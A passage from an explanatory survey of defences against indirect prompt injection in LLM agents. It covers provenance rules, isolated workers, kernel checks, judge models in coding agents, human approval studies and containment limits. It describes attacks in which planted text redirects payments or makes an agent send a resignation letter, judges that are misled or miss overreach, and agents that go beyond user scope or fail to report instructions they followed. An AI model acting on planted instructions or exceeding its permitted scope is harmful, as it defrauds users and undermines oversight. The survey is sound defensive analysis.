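- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past payments.

Ordinary code then looks for the exact value in the permitted sources. The agent can take any steps in any order, so ROPE is less rigid than a fixed plan. Its rules can also accept values from Alice's authenticated messages when a user says "do what Alice's email asks", which a label marking all email as untrusted would not allow.

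In one trace with no attacker, a user asked an agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The agent found the bill and requested a payment of 1,810 to the account printed there. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and anyone able to alter the bill could have changed the number. If the user had paid the supplier before, the router could have chosen the rule that accepts accounts from the user's own records.

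*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on the way operating systems keep each program's memory separate. The main agent starts a worker agent for each tool call. The worker reads the output in its own context and returns only the fields that the main agent asked for, and ordinary code checks their format. The rest of the text disappears with the worker, whereas in an ordinary agent planted text stays in the context and can influence every later decision. In undefended runs with four tool calls, 60.5% of attacks succeeded when the text arrived after the first call, compared with 15.4% after the second.

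However, a format check is weaker than a provenance label. A fraudster's account number has the same format as the supplier's, so it would pass from the worker to the main agent. To protect against altered values, AgentSys relies on other checks that it runs when an agent is about to change something.

Other researchers have moved the check into the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles every request to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. Checking there suits agents that can run arbitrary commands, because there are many ways to read a password file but all of them go through the kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* describes Argus, which does this on Linux. Argus compares each operation with the task the user asked for, stops any process whose operation doesn't fit, and lets the agent continue with the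 rest.

System calls are much lower-level than a user's request, so Argus uses a model to judge the cases that fixed checks cannot settle and does not rely on rules alone. It blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four models, ranging from 61.1% to 100%, on a benchmark its developers built because AgentDojo only simulates tools and produces no system calls to inspect. Two other kernel-level systems, ActPlane and ContractWarden, enforce rules written in advance, an approach the Argus researchers consider impractical for open-ended tasks. Kernel rules also seem better suited to protecting files than payments. A system call shows that the agent has contacted a bank, but the connection is normally encrypted, so the call does not show which account the agent paid.

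### What the rules guarantee

The basic guarantee is only that a tool call that reaches the check will not run unless the policy allows a call with those arguments and labels. Planted text may change which calls the model attempts, but rewording the text does not change the decision on a given call. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this property for ROPE, and no detector has it.

For systems that track provenance, the guarantee extends to the flow of data. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the agent's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secret parts, and let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then

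if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

where =ₗ means that the two agree on everything public. In other words, the same steps cannot copy a secret into a place where an outsider can read it.

The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent takes. If an agent sends a message only when an email mentions a merger, anyone who notices the message learns something about the email. Noninterference, a stronger property, rules out this kind of leak too. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for FIDES, because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly call a tool whose effects an outsider can observe. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a formal model of agents and applies it to a planner built like CaMeL. In that model, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. An address taken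 from an email stays labelled as untrusted however the program later uses it.

These proofs depend on three assumptions, and an operator has to make each of them true.

Someone has to decide which data is trusted, and the labels have to be correct. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clean test of the policy, but it made the labels correct by construction, and nobody running a real inbox knows in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers mention that a system might run a document through an injection detector and change its label to trusted if the detector finds nothing. That would allow more tasks, but any injection the detector missed would then be labelled trusted.

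Labels can also become wrong over time. Suppose an agent saves a stranger's account number in the user's address book, and a later task treats the address book as trusted. The stranger's number is then trusted although nobody approved it. Ma and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in ROPE if the rule for writing to a record is at least as strict as every rule for values later taken from it.

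Enforcement outside the model depends on a correct policy, because code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Ma and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more changeable tasks, changing nothing else, and the check enforced both perfectly. Without any defence, 49.6% of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded. No attacks succeeded when the policy required every value to appear in the user's request, but 30.6% did when it accepted any value found anywhere in the agent's surroundings.

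Using a model to write the policy brings back some of the uncertainty that the rules were supposed to remove. With Claude Opus 4.8 as ROPE's router, 0.3% of the AgentDyn attacks succeeded. With Gemini 3 Flash, 5.8% did, because that model loosened the default rules much more often. The router reads nothing an attacker wrote, so it made these mistakes without being manipulated. When routers were forbidden to loosen any default, no attacks succeeded, but fewer tasks were completed. Progent's developers found similar mistakes on ASB, another benchmark, where 3.9% of attacks succeeded. Most of these attacks used tools that the model had allowed and whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

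A reference monitor's check must be impossible to bypass. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, which is easy to install, but any tools built into the agent then bypass the check. Building Progent into the agent's own code closes that gap. CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for it because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow, even in a restricted version of the language. A purpose-built language with labels in its type system would be easier to verify.

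These rules govern only tool calls, so they do not protect answers such as the résumé score. An attacker may also find a harmful use for calls that the policy allows. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved and names the work of writing and maintaining policies as a main limitation.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the designers have tested their systems on AgentDojo, and nearly all of the attacks failed. The DeepMind researchers write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the attacks. The others give figures:

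| System | Successful attacks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 0, compared with 152 for an ordinary agent | GPT-4o; counts after the researchers reviewed the scoring |
| Progent | 1.0%, compared with 39.9% without it | GPT-4o; every wider policy approved automatically |
| ROPE | 3.7%, 3.7% and 4.6% | Three models; banking, Slack and travel tasks only |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | All checks on; 2.19% with isolated workers alone |

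The rows can't be read as a ranking because the tests used different models, tasks and scoring, and measured different things. Costa and colleagues report that 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with the policy checks off, while none succeeded against an ordinary agent with the checks on. The checks were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks while the checks were on.

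The zero for FIDES also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes. The researchers' review rightly excluded cases in which the benchmark had counted a blocked call as a success, a fault that Ma and colleagues also corrected in their own tests. But the review also excluded cases that an operator might still call attacks, in which the policy permitted what the attacker wanted, such as posting a message to people who were already allowed to read its contents.

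Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is evidence more about its policy-writing model than about its guarantee. Shi, He and colleagues measured it with the system approving every wider policy automatically, to represent a careless user. Under that setting, the agent's permissions can grow whenever the model proposes it, so monotonic confinement no longer restrains anything. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did.

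Adding Progent to models that already resist injection also cut attack success, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign. This supports using both kinds of defence, because the rule check stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's training.

The figures in the table all come from static attacks, which have made weak defences look strong before. Even without an adaptive attacker, a system's results can change with the model and the tasks. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn, 1.7% of static attacks succeeded with GPT-4o, but 14.6% did with GPT-4o-mini and 17.1% with the open model Qwen3-235B. Their system competes with Progent, so a test by a third group would be more convincing.

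## The case for limited model judgement and human approval

Some attacks on Progent and ROPE succeeded because the model that sets their rules for each task had allowed too much. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue in a March 2026 position paper that designers cannot remove models entirely from security decisions. They would use fixed rules wherever those are enough and a tightly limited model where a decision depends on meaning or context, though some cases would still need a person.

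Xiang and colleagues give an example of a decision that code cannot make. A user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them, but the request fails because the service has retired the address the agent planned to use. The agent proposes a newer address and a different way of reading the reply. A program can check that the new address has a valid form, but it can't easily determine whether the address is a sensible replacement or a risky new source of data. Xiang and colleagues compare this to distinguishing cats from dogs in photographs, for which people use trained models because nobody can write the rules in terms of pixels.

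### How the architecture works

The design keeps a plan, which describes how the agent may complete the task, separate from a policy, which describes what the agent is allowed to do. A plan is a series of steps e₁, …, e_T, each made up of an action with its inputs and outputs. The policy is a function π, and π(e) = 1 means that step e is allowed in the current context. The agent then works in a loop:

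1. The orchestrator, a model, turns the user's request into a first plan and policy.
2. The plan and policy approver, usually also a model, reviews both. It can send them back for changes or put a question to the user.
3. The executor, a third model role, turns the next step of the plan into a specific tool call.
4. The policy enforcer allows or blocks the call. It can be ordinary code or a model, depending on how the policy is written, and it can refer risky or unclear cases to a person.
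5. If the enforcer allows the call, the tool runs and returns its output. If not, the executor receives the refusal instead.
6. The executor processes the response and reports to the orchestrator, which may propose a new plan or policy for the next round.

CaMeL has no equivalent of the last step, because its plan never changes. Xiang and colleagues include it because they think many tasks need replanning, but it also lets untrusted text influence the plan and even the rules. The approver therefore has to tell harmless changes from malicious ones.

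Most of these components exist in earlier systems, but the researchers object to how those systems connect them. AgentArmor uses a model to track where data flows, and Progent uses one to update its policy. Both models read raw tool outputs, so an attacker can write directly to the model that makes the security decision. Progent's approval step for wider policies helps only if the approver is paying attention.

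### Keeping the stranger's text away from the judge

Xiang and colleagues would never show raw outside text to a model that judges security. The system would first turn events into a structured record, such as a list of the steps so far and the proposed change to the plan. The model would decide only whether the user's task justifies the change. In the sales example, it might receive the request, the error code and the two addresses, but not the web page that recommended the new address. An attacker might still choose that address, but could not add a paragraph arguing for it.

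This would also make it easier to train the model to resist manipulation, because a judge that only receives records of a known form has to resist only what those records can contain, whereas an ordinary agent has to resist any text a stranger can write.

The paper makes two proposals along these lines. In one, the agent's model lists every instruction it intends to follow before acting. The software then matches the wording of each instruction against the context to find its source, and handles the ones from untrusted content in one of three ways:

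- **By rule.** If only the user and developer should give instructions, the software blocks all the others.
- **By approval.** The user confirms each outside instruction, or each one of a sensitive kind.
- **By a bounded judge.** Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether it should contain instructions at all. A software library's "get started" page probably should. The system rejects instructions from sources that shouldn't have any. For the rest, it keeps a structured record of instructions and their sources, and a judge model reviews each proposed addition without reading the original text.

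Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that training a model to report its intentions faithfully will be easier than training it to ignore every malicious instruction, and will do less harm to its usefulness. An attacker could plant an instruction not to report something, but they answer that the model should report that instruction too. This works only if the model reports faithfully under attack, which is the property in doubt.

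Reporting an injection, rather than silently ignoring it, also warns the user that the rest of the document may be untrustworthy. If a bill contains planted instructions, the user probably shouldn't trust its account number either, but gets no warning if the model ignores the instructions and pays the bill.

The other proposal has a model write a short program to check the data returned by a particular step. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website. The program might accept only a number from the revenue cell of the right table and record where on the page it came from. Ordinary code applies these checks, so prose planted on the page has no effect on the result. A false number in the right cell would still pass, just as a fraudulent account number would pass the format check in AgentSys.

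### The objection that the judge can be misled

A judge model can be manipulated, just like the agent it supervises. Narrowing the judge's inputs makes this harder but not provably impossible. Xiang and colleagues accept this and give up on a full formal guarantee for general-purpose agents. They point out that human assistants also make mistakes and sometimes fall for phishing emails, but don't obey instructions in an unrelated social media post. A secure agent should likewise defeat low-effort attacks and make a successful one require real knowledge and investment.

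This is close to what Google DeepMind's researchers said about defending Gemini, except that Xiang and colleagues also rely on the structure around the model to make attacks harder. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harder attacks become.

The best evidence comes from a forerunner of the first proposal, by some of the same researchers. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) built IntentGuard, which makes a model list its intended instructions at the start of its reasoning and revise the list at the end. Code then looks for each instruction in the untrusted content. If it finds a match, it can either alert the user or delete the passage and run the model again. The tests mainly used deletion, the option closest to deciding by rule.

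IntentGuard was fairly effective against adaptive attacks, in which another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it reduced the attack success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% on AgentDojo and from 100% to 8.5% on Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. It raised no false alerts in runs without an attack, and the share of tasks completed fell in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%.

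The weak point was that the model did not always report the instructions it followed. In the AgentDojo test under attack, it carried out 10.9% of all instructions without having listed them, which was more than a third of those it carried out. Kang and colleagues suggest training models to report better, but they tested only models without such training.

Nobody has tested the rest of the first proposal in this form, and the work most similar to the other ideas differs from them in important ways. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also passes on only the data a step needs, in a strict format, but it uses a model to read the tool output and extract that data. *SIEVE* (2025) checks each action against a graph of expected tool calls and sources for their arguments, and uses model judgement only for actions that the graph cannot settle. It also applies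 rules before models, but it does not include the full architecture.

### Judges already at work in coding agents

Software companies have put judge models into widely used products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Routine actions, such as reading files, run without review. The judge model decides whether to approve riskier actions, so the user doesn't have to.

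This judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because strangers may have written them, and removes the agent's own explanations because the agent might talk the judge into a bad decision. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage, which writes out its reasoning, reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

In tests of the original version, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a request to tidy up code doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

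Removing tool outputs deprives the judge of evidence it may need. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. The same problem arises with the bill payment, as it did when the Gemini judge never received the email.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge's decisions depend on the information it has. The study ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files, where the request often did not say whose files the agent could delete. The three judges approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

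The judges had little basis for blocking most of these actions, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the request, the judges missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. With the original requests, Codex's usual judge missed 77 of 84 actions and a stronger one missed 82.

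Tool outputs became useful once the rules were clear. In a common test across ten model settings, stating the rules cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them to 2%. By removing tool outputs, Anthropic's protection against injection therefore also removes information that a judge sometimes needs. A structured record of each object's owner and status, as Xiang and colleagues describe, might supply the facts without the untrusted text. But all the out-of-scope actions in this study came from harmless requests, so it does not show how these judges would perform against an attacker.

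OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge in Codex denied 99.3% of invented injection cases involving data theft or running an attacker's code. When destructive deletions and data tampering were included, the rate was 90.2%, though OpenAI's researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. Human and automated testers also misled the judge into approving commands. The researchers are fixing those cases, but they do not expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees.

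Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison that it commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Attack success without a judge | Attack success with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about Claude Code's judge, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex figures are more informative, but the mode without a judge also turns off the sandbox, which normally limits what the agent can reach. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either judge.

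### What only the user can decide

Xiang and colleagues think even a perfect model could not answer some questions, because the answer depends on what a particular person wants. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, the word might mean a deadline within a day or a label the user has applied, and the model cannot work out which by reasoning about the emails.

Other cases concern how much risk to accept. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to investigate a stranger's bug report, which includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. The command is relevant to the task, but running it may install malicious software. Someone has to decide whether the developer's request covers that risk. An organisation can decide in advance by forbidding agents to run outside code without approval.

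The researchers want agents to ask such questions, but not so often that they no longer save the user work. They suggest that agents ask more at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant would. They leave the details to future research.

Several of the rule-based systems, including CaMeL and Progent, also refer some decisions to a person. Their protection then depends on whether people read what they approve.

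### How well people check

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the judge model blocked 89% of the same commands.

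The testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline within sessions is harder to explain by low stakes.

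People also rarely notice a manipulated agent when nobody prompts them to look. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people given only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. A constant reminder raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted suspicious output raised it to 25.0%. People with advanced technical experience did slightly worse than the others in all three groups.

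Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave out information the user needs to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows the problem.

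The researchers had 80 people make 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
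| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. The advantage of the consequence summary over the log is less certain, because the margin of error includes zero. Real users would probably do worse with every version, since they don't expect half of all requests to be harmful.

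The summary also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions without human approval, harmful results fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of cases for one agent. Provenance tracking may therefore be more useful as an automatic check than as an aid to a human reviewer.

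### Asking less often

If people tire of approval prompts, a safer system might show them fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with each request, and finds that requesting more approvals can make the outcome less safe. The result is from a model rather than observations of people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit such fatigue.

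Users already reduce the number of approval prompts themselves, often by turning off the protection. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear.

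Standing rules written by users did badly in a test with people outside the software industry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of these. People who set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked about 40%.

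The rules failed mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked. In a third group, a model judge approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. The judge referred all seven excessive actions, but participants blocked them only 53.9% of the time. Even a good judge adds little protection if users approve the actions it refers to them.

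Yan's study did not involve attackers, and some participants may have wanted the extra actions. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the other participants, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

Other designs change what the person approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved commands that ran inside a sandbox. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to engage more with plans. But they may reject plans because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger. The planted text in an indirect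 injection also usually arrives after the user has approved the plan, so the agent would have to ask again whenever that text led it to propose a change.

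## The case for restricting agents and preparing for compromise

Designers add rule checks, judge models and approval prompts to block harmful actions. Several government agencies and AI companies assume that some attacks will get past all of these. They concentrate on limiting what an attacker could do with a misled agent, and advise operators to set those limits before the agent starts work.

### Who expects the problem to last

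In December 2025, two weeks after David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness in all LLMs. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications.

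OpenAI made its admission while announcing a better defence. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a model that attacks the Atlas agent. The attacking model drafted a text to plant, received a simulated record of how the agent would respond, and revised the text several times before settling on a final version. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users. The company expects to keep repeating this process, which should make attacks harder but not end them.

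These statements are expert judgements, not proofs. They are somewhat credible because the companies sell agents and have little reason to exaggerate the weakness. But a company that calls the problem permanent also lowers its customers' expectations and leaves them with part of the responsibility.

OpenAI adds that the nature of injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". That is a fair description of a model's behaviour, but a rule check can still guarantee which tool calls run. David C recommends safeguards of this kind. He differs mainly in emphasis, because he starts with what the agent can access.

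Governments have given stricter advice. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access. They advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature, but they don't claim that injection is unfixable.

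### An agent as a deputy that strangers can confuse

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its designers should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the agent that pays a bill from the inbox, that means asking what a stranger could do with the user's mail and a working payment tool.

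He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an LLM processes information from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The rule restates the looser form of Biba's 1977 scheme in everyday language, and it would stop an agent from paying a stranger's bill after reading it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and a few lies will succeed. The employer trains the worker to be careful, but also sets a maximum refund in the payment software to limit how much one successful lie can cost.

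The comparison reflects a change in the attacks. According to OpenAI, the most effective ones now look more like attempts to manipulate a person than crude commands. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that read like a routine work email and succeeded 50% of the time in a test. OpenAI says that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

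The company therefore looks for paths from a source (any way for an attacker to influence the agent) to a sink (an action that becomes dangerous under that influence). One of its safeguards, Safe Url, protects a sink without needing to recognise the planted text. It checks whether the agent is about to send an outsider something it learned in the conversation. If so, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

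### Rules about combinations of powers

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect the user's secrets and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

The trifecta covers stolen data but not every harmful action. An agent that could read bills and make payments, but had no private data, would pass Willison's test and could still pay a fraudster. Meta credits the trifecta as an inspiration for its own rule, which uses broader categories:

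- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

The bill-paying agent has all three, because it reads strangers' email, has access to the inbox and the bank account, and moves money. Meta's rule leaves its designer three choices:

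- **Remove A.** The agent reads email only from senders the user trusts. A stranger's planted text never reaches it, but neither does a genuine bill from a new supplier. An attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox can still plant text.
- **Remove B.** The agent reads the bill but has no access to the user's inbox or bank account. It can check the arithmetic or look up the supplier online, but it cannot pay.
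- **Remove C.** The agent reads the bill and prepares the payment, and the user confirms it. Alternatively, the software allows payments only to approved accounts.

For the third choice, Meta suggests that an email assistant either send messages only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. A list of trusted recipients would stop the agent from forwarding the inbox to a stranger. But only a check of the draft would have helped with the resignation letter in OpenAI's test, because the user's chief executive would almost certainly have been on the list.

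Meta counts properties per session, so a designer might try to split the task between two sessions. The first could read the bill and write down the account number, and the second, with a fresh context, could make the payment. The fresh context would exclude the attacker's prose, but a fraudulent account number would still reach the second session, as it would pass from a worker to the main agent in AgentSys.

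Meta says its rule addresses the most serious consequences of injection and does not replace least privilege. The rule doesn't prevent a false answer, for example, and it can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Limiting what a misled agent can cost

Removing a whole category of power from an agent is blunt, and most official advice also covers agents that keep some dangerous powers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers two measures for comparing such agents. An agent's effective blast radius is the harm still possible when all the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision.

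A spending limit is the easiest control to measure. Let p be the largest payment the agent may make, n the number of payments it may make in a day, and d the number of days before anyone notices a fraud. Then

maximum loss = p × n × d

With a limit of $500 per payment and four payments a day, a fraud that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most $6,000. The daily limit is needed because an attacker can send many small bills. The bank or payment software has to enforce both limits, since a misled agent could ignore an instruction in its prompt. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

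An agent can stay within its spending limits and still exceed its authority. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, so it tries to renew. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An attacker could exploit this with a bill within every numerical limit, so OpenAI recommends separate approval for any new commitment.

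The keys, tokens and other credentials that give an agent access to other systems should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate why with a hypothetical procurement agent. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. This activity looks like the trusted agent's normal work in the records, which delays discovery.

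A short-lived credential would reduce what the attacker could do later, although it wouldn't prevent a fraudulent payment during the task. Operators also need separate ways to stop an agent and cancel its access. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a valid token in another system, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files an agent can open and which outside addresses it can contact. In August 2026 Willison discussed a case where the judge model in Claude Code had allowed a malicious program to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it. He agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that only a sandbox makes agents safe to run when an attacker might target them. Their advice for unattended coding agents also includes restricted network access, monitoring, and keeping passwords and keys out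 of the agent's environment. Willison later acknowledged that the case was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. It still shows why an operator might want limits that don't depend on a judge's decisions.

Logs help operators discover an attack and repair the damage. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. The joint guidance advises keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them and having a person review any request to delete them. However, an agent's long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which important events can be hard to find.

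Each control does something different for the bill-paying agent:

| Control | What it takes from the attacker | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved accounts only | Payment to a new account | Have a listed supplier paid too much or twice |
| Spending limit | A large theft | Steal up to the limit |
| Credential for one task | Use of the bank connection afterwards | Redirect the payment during the task |
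| Sandbox | Access to other files and unapproved addresses | Redirect the payment, because the bank is an approved address |
| One-day delay before money moves | An immediate, final payment | Succeed if nobody checks that day |
| Protected logs | A way to cover up the attack | Succeed at least once |

Only the list of approved accounts directly prevents the theft in this example. The spending limit reduces its size, and the delay and the logs help only if someone looks. Combining these measures is much stronger than using any single one, but it still depends on a bank that enforces the limits and a person who checks the payments.

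### The objection that useful agents need all three powers

The main objection is that people want agents for work that combines these powers. The assistant Meta uses to introduce its rule has all three properties, since it reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. Meta concedes that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

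The other rules have similar drawbacks. The Record reports that the person who proposed lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it processes acknowledged that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks seems to rule out paying bills from an inbox. In the headline of *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, The Decoder says the admission casts doubt on the whole vision of AI agents.

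One reply is that designers can limit a capability instead of removing it. In Meta's example, a travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details. It may open only web addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it has constructed, because an agent can leak a secret by writing it into an address. The user confirms each booking, but most of the assistant's work, such as comparing flights and hotels, needs no approval.

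An agent's permissions can also change as it works. Meta describes an agent that starts with access to the internet but not to private systems, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal data. This works for writing a report that combines public and confidential information, but not for paying the bill, because the agent has to make the payment after it has read the untrusted text.

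In other tasks, a draft is nearly as useful as a finished action. OpenAI describes a coding agent that, while fixing a bug, finds planted instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent can propose changes but cannot deploy them, and the repository's rules block the unsafe ones. The attacker may waste the agent's time or get it to write a bad proposal, but that proposal doesn't reach the live product.

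Human approval is the weakest answer to the objection. Meta relies on it whenever a task needs all three properties, yet few of the testers in Anthropic's study rejected a dangerous command. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could take over some of these checks, but this would bring back a judge model that an attacker might manipulate. Limits enforced by ordinary software don't have this problem, so they are a better answer where designers can find suitable ones.

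David C accepts that for some tasks no suitable limit exists. He writes that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM. However, OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools that nobody supervises. For example, if an organisation forbids an inbox agent, its staff may connect their own.

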